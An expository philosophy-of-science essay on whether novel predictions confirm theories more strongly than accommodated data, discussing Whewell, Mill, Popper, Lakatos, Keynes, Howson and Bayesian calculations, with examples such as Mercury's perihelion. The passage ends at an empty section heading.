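# Novel Prediction versus Accommodation in Confirming Scientific Theories

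## What the dispute over prediction and accommodation is about

The dispute over prediction and accommodation in the philosophy of science is about how strongly a theory is supported by the facts it fits. Scientists sometimes build a theory to fit results they already have, and sometimes find that a theory also fits results they didn't use to build it. Many people have felt that the second kind of fit supports a theory more strongly. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued over whether this is right and what could justify it.

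Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, introduce the problem with three imaginary scientists. The first uses her theory to predict a result that nobody has observed, runs the experiment and gets the result. The second collects her evidence first and then alters her theory to fit it. The third secretly collects evidence first and adjusts her theory to it. She then announces the result as a prediction, and the experiment comes out as she knew it would.

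This last scientist is plainly deceiving people, but only about the order of events. Her data are genuine and her theory fits them. Yet the philosopher Michael Gardner, whom Douglas and Magnus quote, thought that such a lie "would be a form of scientific dishonesty akin to fabricating experimental results". If he is right, she is claiming more support for her theory than she has, which makes sense only if a theory gains less support from being fitted to data than from predicting them. The view that it does is called predictivism. On the opposing view, accommodationism, all three scientists have equally good evidence, and the deceiver lied about something incidental.

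The example does not settle the matter, because the lie may hide something besides the order. Colleagues who hear a prediction will assume that its author did not try a dozen versions of the theory and keep the one that worked. An accommodationist can agree that they needed to know about the dozen versions and still deny that the order itself matters. The honest scientists may also have ended up with different theories, one patched and the other not. A fair comparison has to keep the theory and the data the same and vary only the history.

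### Prediction, accommodation and novelty

An accommodation is a match between a theory and a fact that the theorist used in building the theory. Most philosophers now use "prediction" to mean a match with a fact that the theorist did not use, even if everyone had known the fact for centuries. In ordinary speech, a prediction has to be about something not yet known.

Suppose a student hangs light weights on a spring, measures how far it stretches, and works out a rule relating weight to stretch. Years earlier, her teacher hung a much heavier weight on the same spring and recorded the result in a notebook she has never opened. Her rule gives his figure exactly. The figure has use-novelty because she did not use it to work out the rule, but it lacks temporal novelty because her teacher already knew it. If he had made the measurement after she proposed the rule, the figure would have had both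 kinds of novelty. Temporal novelty guarantees use-novelty, since a fact that nobody knows cannot be used to build a theory, but facts often have use-novelty without temporal novelty.

Early writers on the subject had temporal novelty in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), this implausibly made the strength of evidence depend on when it was obtained. It is hard to believe that the student's rule would be any better supported if her teacher had picked up the heavy weight later. The best-known real case is Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers knew this long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein had not used this fact to construct his theory, so it could still give the theory the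 stronger support credited to predictions.

But use-novelty is harder to establish than a date. Douglas and Magnus list Mercury among the cases that scholars have repeatedly examined without agreeing. They suggest treating the match as an accommodation where the history is unclear. This now makes little difference to a theory's support, because most predictivists since the late 1980s have accepted that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support. Under the earlier doctrine of Imre Lakatos, which counted only novel predictions, the theory would have received no support from the match.

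A deeper objection is that use-novelty makes a theory's standing depend on facts about the person who proposed it. Jarrett Leplin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as typical of the critics, could not see how a theorist's hopes, knowledge or intentions might affect whether the theory is any good. The spring stretches as it does whether or not the student peeked at the notebook, so any defence of predictivism has to explain why the peeking should matter to someone who only wants to know how the spring behaves.

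### Bayes' rule and surprising evidence

Evidence confirms a theory, in the sense used by most parties to the dispute, when it raises the theory's probability. It need not raise it very far. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Write T for the theory, E for the evidence, and P(T | E) for the probability of T given E. Then:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) ÷ (P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not-T) × P(not-T))

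P(T) is the prior probability, which a person gives the theory before taking the evidence into account, and P(T | E) is the posterior probability, which she should give it afterwards.

Suppose a theory has a prior of 0.10 and entails a fact that would have a probability of only 0.05 if the theory were false. Of a thousand such theories, 100 are true and 900 are false. All 100 true theories match the fact, and so do 45 of the false ones, by luck. The posterior is therefore 100/145, or 0.69. If the fact were a fairly ordinary one, with a probability of 0.5 even if the theory were false, 450 false theories would match it and the posterior would be only 0.18.

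These cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false. The ratio is 20 for the surprising fact and 2 for the ordinary one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9 in the surprising case and 2 to 9 in the ordinary one.

This explains well why scientists prize surprising evidence, but it doesn't support predictivism, because no term in the calculation depends on when anyone learned the fact or whether the theorist used it. A scientist can fit her theory to a surprising result, and she can also predict something unsurprising, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Surprise and novelty are easy to confuse because the famous predictions of science tend to have both.

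The history can make a difference only if it enters the calculation as further evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes O for the statement that the theorist used E in constructing T. Predictivism is then the claim that P(T | E and not-O) is greater than P(T | E and O).

The thousand theories give some idea of when that might hold. Suppose the scientists proposing them all look at the surprising fact first and discard every theory that fails to match it. The same 145 theories survive, 100 of them true, and a survivor is exactly as credible as a theory that predicted the fact. But suppose the scientists instead alter the 855 failures until they match, without making any of them true. Now all thousand theories fit and only 100 are true, so an outsider who learns that a theory fits should still give it a 0.10 probability of being true. The evidence came before the finished theory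 in both cases, so the fit is uninformative in the second because of how the scientists used the evidence.

### Whewell and Mill

The argument goes back at least to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when natural philosophers disagreed about the "method of hypothesis", the practice of postulating unobservable things, such as an ether that carries light, to explain what people observed. Critics objected that an ingenious author could adjust such a hypothesis to fit any data. The Cambridge polymath William Whewell accepted that this was a danger, and noted that ancient astronomers had added new circles to their model of the heavens each time they found a new irregularity in the planets' motions. But he thought that a theory's agreement with facts its author had not foreseen removed this worry. He argued that such agreement "cannot be the work of chance" and implies that the theory contains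 a large portion of truth.

Whewell thought it good evidence for a hypothesis if it predicted more facts of the kind it was meant to explain, and much better evidence if it also explained facts of a quite different kind, which he called the consilience of inductions. His favourite example was gravitation. Newton had inferred a universal force from the motions of the moon and planets, and the same force also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow swing in the direction of the Earth's axis. Astronomers had known about precession since antiquity, but Whewell was impressed that the theory explained it "without adjustment for the purpose". This is essentially use-novelty, though he did not use the term. Coko, in *Hypothesis and Consilience*, finds the same preference in other nineteenth-century writers, including the astronomer John Herschel. They reasoned that a false hypothesis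 would be unlikely to fit such a variety of facts by coincidence.

Whewell also cared about timing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he valued predicting unknown facts more than explaining known ones, and thought that the discovery of Neptune in 1846, where Newtonian calculations had predicted, would be miraculous if Newton's theory were not true.

John Stuart Mill disagreed. He wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them much weight. He used light as his example. If light already behaves like vibrations in an elastic fluid in a great many respects, he argued, nobody should be surprised when it does so in one more. Even twenty such coincidences would show only that light and vibrating fluids obey some of the same laws, which people already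 knew. They would not establish that the fluid exists.

Whewell answered with a comparison. If someone copies a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered and guesses those letters correctly, he argued, that person must have understood the inscription. Mill replied that a mistaken reading that made sense of all the visible letters would very probably make sense of the last few as well.

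In Bayesian terms, Whewell and Mill disagreed about the probability that a theory will get the next fact right if it is false. Whewell thought it close to zero. Mill thought it quite high for any theory with a long record of success, since a false theory with such a record must have a good deal in common with the true one. Physicists eventually gave up the ether, which favored Mill on that point. It also contradicted Whewell's claim that no hypothesis supported by consilience had ever turned out false, since the wave theory of light, including the ether, was one of his two main examples. His more careful claim, that such success implies a large portion of truth, held up better, because the mathematics of waves remained in use after the ether was abandoned.

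Neither Mill nor Whewell quite isolated the effect of whether the theory or the evidence came first. Mill's argument is about how much any further agreement can add, and it would apply equally to old and new facts. Whewell did not distinguish between whether a fact was surprising, whether it differed in kind from earlier evidence, and whether the theory's author had used it. Douglas and Magnus report that historians of the debate place Leibniz and Pierre Duhem on Whewell's side and John Maynard Keynes on Mill's. Keynes thought predictions were appealing because they usually had better grounds behind them.

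### Strong and weak, global and local

Philosophers have since split predictivism into several claims, some much easier to defend than others. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself than accommodation. Weak predictivism holds that prediction matters as a sign of some other merit in the theory or in how its author works, so it adds little once that merit can be assessed directly. David Harker, for instance, allows that prediction may be a fallible sign of explanatory power, but adds that anyone who can judge explanatory power directly does not need the sign.

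The other main distinction is between global predictivists, who hold that predictions are always superior to accommodations, and local predictivists, who hold this only for certain cases. The global claim looks hard to sustain. Suppose a librarian counts the books on a shelf and concludes that there are 412. Her hypothesis comes entirely from the evidence for it, yet a colleague who guessed 412 before making the same careful count would have no more reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these distinctions also cut across the two kinds of novelty. Someone can be a strong predictivist about facts unknown at the time and a weak one about facts that were known but not used to build the theory.

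Hardly anyone rejects weak predictivism outright. In a paper against the epistemic value of prediction, Robin Collins concedes that learning that a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure, and so give us a reason to believe it. But he denies that this information helps someone who already knows the relevant features of the theory.

Suppose an observer has the complete theory, all the data, and the laboratory notebooks recording how the theorist got from one to the other, so she can see every patch for herself. Strong predictivists say that, even for her, it counts in the theory's favour that it fits data that weren't used to build it. Collins, and weak predictivists generally, say that this no longer gives the theory an advantage.

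Much depends on what the observer knows. She could learn from notebooks what the theorist did and in what order, but she might not learn how far to trust the theorist's judgement, or the instruments and background assumptions behind it. A run of successful predictions could still help her judge that. Roger White defends a form of strong predictivism on roughly this ground. Douglas and Magnus object to the thought experiment because working scientists never have a theory fully laid out before them and have to judge it while much about it is still unclear.

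## Popper and Lakatos: only risky or novel predictions count

Mill gave no special weight to successful predictions. Karl Popper, the best-known defender of prediction in twentieth-century philosophy, thought that a theory's agreement with the facts counted only if the theory had run a real risk of disagreeing with them. Imre Lakatos extended this view from single theories to traditions of research.

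### Popper on risk

In 1919, many of Popper's friends in Vienna admired Marx and the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled that these thinkers' theories seemed able to explain practically everything in their fields, and that his friends saw confirming instances everywhere. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

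His friends took this as a sign of strength, but Popper came to think it was a weakness. If a theory fits the murder and the rescue equally well, seeing the rescue is no evidence for or against it. General relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the sun, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 might have found that it didn't.

Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He also held that "confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions". He considered a prediction risky if people who did not know the theory would have expected it to fail.

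Popper accepted David Hume's argument that no number of observations can justify a general law, and he concluded that evidence cannot make a theory even probable. He called a theory that survived a severe test "corroborated", but he meant this only as a report of the tests it had survived so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him a predictivist only in a broad sense, because he ranked predictions above accommodations but thought that neither could confirm a theory.

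This created a problem for Popper, because he also told scientists to tentatively accept theories that survive testing. Suppose an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge with either a formula that has survived a hundred hard tests or one that nobody has tried. Any sensible engineer would use the tested formula, but if the tests give her no reason to expect it to work next time, it is hard to see why she should. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised an objection of this kind, and Popper never found a convincing answer. Many later philosophers kept his demand for risky predictions but dropped his ban on probability.

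### Ad hoc hypotheses

Scientists can often rescue a theory that has failed a test by adding an assumption. Popper called the assumption ad hoc if they introduced it to deal with one particular difficulty and it could not be tested independently. The philosopher John Worrall mentions creationists who explain fossils by supposing that God drew pictures in the rocks when he made them. This assumption accounts for every fossil found so far but doesn't predict what fossils people will find next.

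Popper thought an explanation was close to circular if the only evidence for it was the thing it explained. In his example, someone says that the sea is rough because the sea god is angry and, when asked how he knows the god is angry, points to the rough sea. Greg Bamford, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses, pointed out that a circular argument would have to use the anger and the waves as evidence for each other. Here the waves are supposed to be evidence of the anger, but the anger is only supposed to explain the waves. People often reason this way. Someone who finds fresh footprints in the snow concludes that a person walked past, and the walker explains the footprints even though they are the only evidence of him. The sea god explanation is weak because nothing favours an angry god over countless other invisible causes that would explain the waves equally well.

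Popper also objected that ad hoc additions don't make a theory more testable, and that science should move towards theories that rule out more. This objection is better, but it concerns how research should proceed, and an untestable addition may still be true. It may also become testable. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. Critics could fairly call this ad hoc, and Pauli doubted that anyone would ever detect the particle, but physicists did so in 1956.

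Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, distinguished three senses in which a hypothesis can be called ad hoc. It may have no new testable consequences, it may have some that nobody has yet verified, or it may not fit the ideas that have guided the research so far. A hypothesis that is merely unverified, as the neutrino was for a quarter of a century, needs more work and should not be thrown out.

### Lakatos's research programmes

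Scientists seldom abandon a good theory because of one failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Lakatos thought they were right, and that every worthwhile theory develops amid observations that seem to contradict it. He therefore wanted to judge a series of theories over time.

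In Lakatos's *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, a research programme is a series of theories with a "hard core" of claims that its supporters agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they change when observations conflict with predictions. The hard core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravitation. Its protective belt included assumptions about the number and masses of the planets.

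A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions turn out to be right. The Newtonian programme was progressive in both ways when Urbain Le Verrier's calculations of an unseen planet's position led astronomers to Neptune. He later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from Newtonian predictions, and proposed a planet closer to the sun, called Vulcan. This was another novel prediction, but astronomers searched for decades without finding the planet. If the Newtonians had then declared Vulcan invisible, they would have fitted Mercury's orbit perfectly without predicting anything new.

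Lakatos called a research programme degenerating when its supporters only accommodate facts that are already known. They can always do this if they are patient enough, because they are free to change the programme's protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. A false programme can therefore accommodate as many known facts as a true one, without its supporters getting any better at predicting new ones. Lakatos also used degeneration as his test for pseudoscience.

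The argument has some force, but it doesn't show that absorbed facts are worthless. Absorbing ten facts with one small change is more impressive than absorbing them with ten separate changes, and a rule that counts only novel facts treats the two alike. The rule is also hard to apply at the time. Lakatos compared programmes over the long run, which was little help to an astronomer of the 1860s who knew that an unseen planet had explained Uranus's orbit and had to decide whether to keep looking for Vulcan. Nor did Lakatos take a progressive record as a sign that any particular theory was true. In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere complains on this ground that Lakatos and Popper had changed the subject, because earlier champions of prediction had wanted reasons to believe a theory.

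### Mercury and the meaning of novelty

At first Lakatos, like Popper, had temporal novelty in mind. Mercury's orbit made this view hard to maintain. The unexplained shift in its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, is about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein, on 18 November 1915, derived the right figure from his nearly finished theory of general relativity. Physicists thought this was strong evidence for the theory, but it would not be evidence if only previously unknown facts counted.

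Popper's definition of risk does not settle whether Einstein's prediction about Mercury's orbit was risky, because the answer depends on what people would have expected if they had not known his theory. Someone relying on Newton would have expected no extra movement, which makes the prediction risky, but someone relying on the astronomical tables would have expected exactly what Einstein derived, which makes it safe.

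Zahar's solution was to look at how Einstein had built the theory. He called a fact novel if it had not belonged to the "problem-situation" that governed the theory's construction, and he gave Mercury as his example. Michael Gardner later noticed that the example does not fit the definition. A theorist may hope to explain a fact without using it to build the theory, and Einstein certainly had Mercury in mind. According to MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*, he could do the calculation so quickly in 1915 because he and Michele Besso had already done it for earlier versions of the theory. One of those versions gave about 18 arcseconds, and Einstein later listed this result among his reasons for abandoning it.

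Although Einstein wanted his theory to explain Mercury's orbit, he arrived at the equations of 1915 from other requirements, such as that the laws of physics take the same form in every coordinate system and agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. The equations contained no free parameter that he could have adjusted to produce the unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century. In this sense the precession has use-novelty, the notion that later writers took from Zahar. Worrall made it more exact by asking whether a theorist had used a fact to construct the theory, whereas Zahar's definition had suggested asking whether she had devised the theory to explain it. Mercury is a harder case if "using" a fact includes rejecting drafts of the theory because they don't fit it.

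Alan Musgrave, another philosopher close to Popper and Lakatos, wanted to define novelty without asking when a fact became known or what the theorist was thinking about. In 1974 he proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not predict it. By this definition, Mercury's orbit counts as novel for Einstein's theory because Newton's theory gets it wrong.

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, objects that Musgrave's account gives strange results for facts that a new theory and its older rival both predict. The precession of the equinoxes, caused by a slow swing of the Earth's axis, follows as naturally from Einstein's theory as from Newton's. On Musgrave's account, it therefore gives Einstein's theory no support, and it must have stopped supporting Newton's theory when general relativity appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the evidence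 had changed. Musgrave could reply that the relevant rival is the one that existed when a theory was first proposed, but precession would then always support Newton's theory and never Einstein's.

Worrall argues that Musgrave confused support with extra support. Suppose two rival theories each have a prior of 0.2 and both entail some fact. The remaining 0.6 belongs to other possibilities, which give the fact a probability of only 0.1. Observing the fact raises the probability of each rival to 0.2/0.46, or about 0.43. The fact doesn't help scientists choose between the two theories, but it more than doubles the probability of each. Musgrave's definition works well for picking out the facts that do help scientists choose between two theories.

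### The null support thesis

According to the null support thesis, a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit. The philosopher Colin Howson traced the thesis to Francis Bacon and Descartes in *Fitting your theory to the facts* (1990). Popper and Lakatos accepted it too, which was easy for them because they denied that evidence of any kind makes a theory more probable. The thesis is more interesting when held by someone who thinks that predictions do support theories, as Ronald Giere did. In 1984 he argued that facts built into a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken", and concluded that their fit with it is no evidence of its truth.

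Giere had set out the reasoning more fully the year before. He defines a good test as a procedure that will probably lead people to accept a hypothesis if it is true and reject it if it is false. His example is Augustin Fresnel, who entered a wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, for a French Academy prize awarded in 1819. Fresnel already knew the pattern that light makes at a straight edge and would not consider any model that failed to produce it. Whatever model he submitted was therefore almost certain to match the pattern, whether or not it was right about diffraction in general. One of the judges then worked out that Fresnel's model put a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. Fresnel had not used this spot in choosing his model, and a false model would very probably have got it wrong. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

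Giere adds that the spot would have been just as good a test if somebody had seen it a century earlier, provided Fresnel had not used it. He still advises scientists to prefer results that nobody knew, because it is very hard to be sure that a theorist who knew a result was not influenced by it.

Howson thought the talk of chances was a muddle. In his view, a finished hypothesis has a fixed content, which a given fact either contradicts or does not, whereas the experiment might have come out differently. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, reads Giere more charitably. She takes him to mean that the theorist would have built a hypothesis to match the results whatever they were, so this method could never have produced a mismatch.

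That is true of anyone who fits a hypothesis to data, but the null support thesis does not follow from it, as Howson showed with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back before drawing the next, and 620 are black. She then proposes that between 59 and 65 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. She built this hypothesis to fit the draws, and if she had drawn 300 black tickets, she would have said between 27 and 33 per cent. Yet the draws support her hypothesis very strongly, because whatever the true proportion is, someone who follows this procedure will name a range that contains it at least 94 times in 100.

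A procedure can therefore guarantee a fit without guaranteeing one "even if" the hypothesis is wildly mistaken. If only 40 per cent of the tickets had been black, she would almost certainly have drawn about 400 black tickets and proposed a different hypothesis. Her procedure always produces a hypothesis that fits and seldom produces a false one, so it is a good test by Giere's own standard.

He had left room for this. He wrote that the straight-edge pattern could count as a test of Fresnel's theory if we knew how probable it was that Fresnel, working under that constraint, would find a satisfactory model. He thought this probability was at best unknown and perhaps fairly low, since even experienced scientists often come up with bad models. For the urn, we know the probability is high because everyone could take for granted, before the first draw, that the draws were random and that only one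 number was missing. Nobody in 1819 had a comparable list of the possible theories of light.

The same data can lead to a hypothesis and support it, as when a teacher averages her pupils' marks. Mayo gives an example from outside statistics, the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, but few people took them seriously. Investigators then found an identification number on a piece of the van that had carried the bomb, and traced it to the man who had rented the van. The number led them to the hypothesis that he had rented it and was also excellent evidence for that hypothesis, because it was very unlikely to have led to him if he had not.

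### The theorist's biography

The null support thesis is false, then, but fitted evidence does give a theory little support when the way of fitting it would often have produced a false theory that fitted just as well. Popper's Freudians and Adlerians fitted their evidence in this way, as did anyone free to keep adding invisible planets, but the urn-drawer did not. Applying this weaker claim requires knowing how the theorist worked, which brings back the worry that use-novelty makes a theory's support depend on her biography.

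Musgrave raised a worry about the view that evidence supports a theory only if it is use-novel, meaning that it wasn't used to construct the theory. Suppose two physicists independently arrive at the same theory, one by starting from Mercury's orbit and the other without having heard of that orbit. On this view, the orbit supports the theory as the second physicist proposed it but not as the first did. Worrall, who defended use-novelty for decades, agrees that this looks absurd.

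Gardner suggested asking only whether the theorist knew the fact, since she might tailor a theory to it without noticing. This is easier to check, but it would again rule out Mercury. Worrall's early answer was that historians can use papers, notes and letters to find out what went into a theory, without looking into anyone's mind. But such records may not settle the question, since Mayo points out that Worrall and Giere both studied Fresnel and disagreed about whether he had used the straight-edge pattern.

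A better answer starts from Giere's idea that how a theorist arrived at a theory matters as part of the test. How a pollster picked her respondents greatly affects whether her figures are evidence of what voters think, even though it doesn't change what they think. Similarly, how a physicist arrived at a theory can affect what other people may conclude from its fit with the data, even though it doesn't affect whether the theory is true.

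This also considerably weakens Musgrave's example. Once the second physicist has reached the theory without using Mercury, everyone, including the first physicist, can see that Mercury is not needed to reach it. It then hardly matters which of them used the fact. The important question is whether the theory could have been constructed without it, and the theory's content and other evidence may be enough to answer that. By 2006 Worrall had moved in this direction. He still defended something that looked like use-novelty, but he now argued that, properly understood, it was a logical rather than a historical account of confirmation.

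## Keynes and Howson: prediction earns nothing extra

If confirmation depends only on the logical relations between a theory and the evidence, it makes no difference whether the theorist predicted a fact or built the theory to fit it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes took this view and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Howson, whose urn example counts against the null support thesis, later turned Keynes's argument into a calculation.

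### Keynes's explanation

Keynes was answering the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that scientists must say what property they are looking for before they examine their cases. Peirce reasoned that the objects in any collection share some property, so finding one afterwards shows nothing. He took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who had died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Nobody would expect this to hold for the sixth poet. Peirce compared this with an argument by the chemist Lyon Playfair, who had noticed that the densities of diamond, graphite and charcoal were close to the square root, cube root and fourth root of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. Playfair expected other elements to follow the same rule.

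Keynes agreed that these were bad generalisations, but denied that proposing them sooner would have made them any better. They rest on very few cases and are unconnected to anything else we know. A rough calculation supports him. A little over a third of two-digit numbers have the poets' property, so five random ages would all have it about once in 150 tries. Someone who gave the law a prior probability of one in a million should raise this to about one in 7,000 and still think the law almost certainly false. This holds whether she thought of the law before or after she opened the dictionary.

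Keynes thought prediction appeals to people because they mistakenly attribute to timing a difference that comes from prior grounds. People seldom propose a hypothesis for no reason, so someone who proposes one before seeing the data usually has grounds for it in what she already knows. The data then add to the support from those grounds. A hypothesis devised to fit the data may have no other grounds, so it usually ends up with less support in total.

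Keynes thought that a mere guess gains nothing from the "lucky fact" that it came before the cases that verify it. Suppose a doctor who knows how lead affects the brain proposes that children living near a smelter will do worse at school, and then finds that pattern in school records. A clerk who has never heard of lead poisoning notices the same pattern in the same records. The doctor has better reason to believe the hypothesis, but only because she knows about lead, and once she tells the clerk about it, they have the same evidence. Someone who had guessed the hypothesis at random the year before would have no better reason to believe it than the clerk had at first.

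The Nautical Almanac lists the future positions of the sun, moon and planets for navigators, and some people said that its daily success was the best proof of the laws of dynamics. Keynes thought this evidence was strong because the positions were so varied and astronomers had calculated them all on one principle. By his reasoning, an almanac of past positions calculated in the same way would be just as good. He made an exception only where there was reason to doubt an investigator's impartiality, since someone who has to name a hypothesis in advance has less opportunity to manipulate the figures. Finnur Dellsén has since argued that worries about honesty can also favour accommodation.

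According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein also thinks predictivism only looks plausible, but he attributes its apparent plausibility to other factors, such as how scientists selected their evidence. For example, a poll taken at a golf club is poor evidence of how a country will vote, whether the pollster formed his hypothesis before or after taking the poll.

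Keynes's explanation works less well for patterns that had no other grounds when people proposed them. Johann Balmer found a formula that fit the measurements of some of the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. It also gave wavelengths he did not know about, and these turned out to be right, although nobody could explain why the formula worked until Niels Bohr did in 1913. In *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Howson (1989) takes up Carl Hempel's question of whether the new wavelengths would have confirmed the formula just as strongly if Balmer had known them from the start.

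Keynes held that the number and variety of instances matter, so he would have counted the new wavelengths simply as more instances. His own example, Bode's law, suggests that he was right not to be too impressed by successful predictions. The law is a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun, with no other support. Uranus, discovered in 1781, fitted the law's prediction well, but Neptune is much closer to the sun than the law implies.

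A predictivist could reply that if Balmer had started with all the wavelengths, he would have been free to choose a more complicated formula to fit them. This is true, but anyone can see how complicated a formula is by looking at it. Howson's argument shows how a Bayesian can account for this flexibility without asking about the formula's history.

### Howson's calculation

Howson considered theories with a free parameter, a quantity that the theory leaves open and data must fix. In *Reply to Hudson* (2007), he recalls an example in which a follower of Newton explains Mercury's unexpected movement by supposing a cloud of dust near the sun and choosing whatever density gives the right figure. Einstein's theory needed no such adjustment, and most people feel that it deserves more credit.

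Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.2 and entails some fact. Theory B also has a prior of 0.2, but it has a free parameter with ten equally likely values. One value entails the fact, and the other nine entail that it will not occur. B with the value that entails the fact is "fitted B", and its prior is a tenth of 0.2, or 0.02. Other theories share the remaining 0.6 and give the fact a probability of 0.1.

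| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.714 |
| Fitted B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.071 |
| B with any other value | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other theories | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.214 |

The products add up to 0.28, which is the probability of the fact before anyone has observed it. Dividing each product by 0.28 gives the posteriors.

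Both hypotheses entail the fact, so observing it multiplies the probability of each by 1/0.28, or 3.57. A ends up ten times as probable as fitted B only because it was ten times as probable before the observation. B could have fitted ten different results, so its prior of 0.2 had to be divided among ten versions. If someone had guessed the right value of the parameter beforehand, she would have predicted the fact, but her hypothesis would still be fitted B, with a posterior of 0.071.

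The fact does count against B as a general theory. It lowers the combined probability of all the versions of B from 0.2 to 0.071, and the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of A over B as a whole. This may be why people feel that the dust cloud does Newton's theory no credit. Howson complains that Worrall once wrongly inferred from this sound point that the fact doesn't support the fitted version either. In the example, the fact more than triples the probability of fitted B.

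Howson described the result differently because he measured support by subtracting the prior from the posterior. By this measure A gains 0.514 and fitted B only 0.051. He even wrote that there is "a virtue in prediction per se", although he sided with Keynes. Hudson (2006), in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, had already objected that this advantage has nothing to do with prediction. If A's prior had been 0.01, fitted B would have gained twice as much as A, even though A would still have predicted the fact. Howson accepted this and thought it was right, since a theory with a prior of zero cannot gain anything by predicting. But then the "virtue" belongs to theories with higher priors, and subtraction gives them more support from any fact they entail, however their authors arrived at them.

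Howson also claimed that a fitted theory ends up as probable as the unfitted theory was at the start. This would make the posterior of fitted B 0.2 instead of 0.071. The claim, unlike his main argument, depends on what he called a mild independence assumption, that the truth of the general theory makes no difference to how probable the fact is. The assumption is false in the example, where the fact has a probability of 0.1 given B and 0.28 overall. It will often be false when a rigid rival entails the fact and a flexible theory could have fitted many other results.

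### The problem of old evidence

The calculation gives the fact a probability of 0.28, but scientists usually know a fact already when they ask how strongly it supports a theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that this is a serious problem for Bayesians. Someone who is certain of a fact E should give it a probability of 1, whatever theory T she considers. Bayes' rule then gives P(T | E) = P(T), so E cannot confirm any theory. By this reasoning, Mercury's orbit would have given Einstein's theory no support in 1915. Allowing for slight doubt hardly helps, because a fact with a probability of 0.99 can multiply a theory's probability by at most about 1.01.

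This is a poor argument for temporal novelty because it excludes too much. It would rule out known facts as evidence whether or not the theorist had used them. It would also rule out predictions as soon as they were confirmed, so the bending of starlight would have stopped supporting Einstein's theory once astronomers were sure of it.

Howson replied in 1984 that we should use the probabilities a person would have if she did not know E. The figure of 0.28 is such a probability. The imagined person does not know E and can learn it only once, so this method would not let a scientist count the same fact in a theory's favour over and over, as Hudson worries it would.

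Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, deny that there was ever a problem. They give the example of a disease that affects 1 per cent of people and a blood test that detects 99 per cent of cases but gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. A doctor who knows for certain that a patient tested positive still asks how probable that result would be if the patient were ill or healthy, and concludes that the probability of illness is about 17 per cent. For Mercury's orbit, they cite a calculation by the astronomer William Jefferys and the statistician James Berger, which favours Einstein's theory over Newton's by about 30 to 1.

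The doctor's question has a clear answer because researchers have tested many healthy people. It is much less clear what a physicist in 1915 would have believed if she had not known about Mercury's orbit. Nobody would have proposed Vulcan, and she might have trusted Newton's theory more. It is also hard to say what probability a theorist would have given her theory without the fact it accommodates, if she would never have thought of the theory without that fact.

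In 1983 Daniel Garber suggested a different answer. Einstein had long known how Mercury moved, and in November 1915 he learned that his equations entailed it. Garber thought that learning this confirmed the theory. His account explains well why Einstein became more confident that month, but not why the orbit still supports the theory for a student who learns of the fact and the derivation in the same lecture. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Howson's reply still seems adequate for comparing prediction with accommodation, because it sets aside knowledge of the fact in both cases and so favours neither.

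### Horwich and Collins

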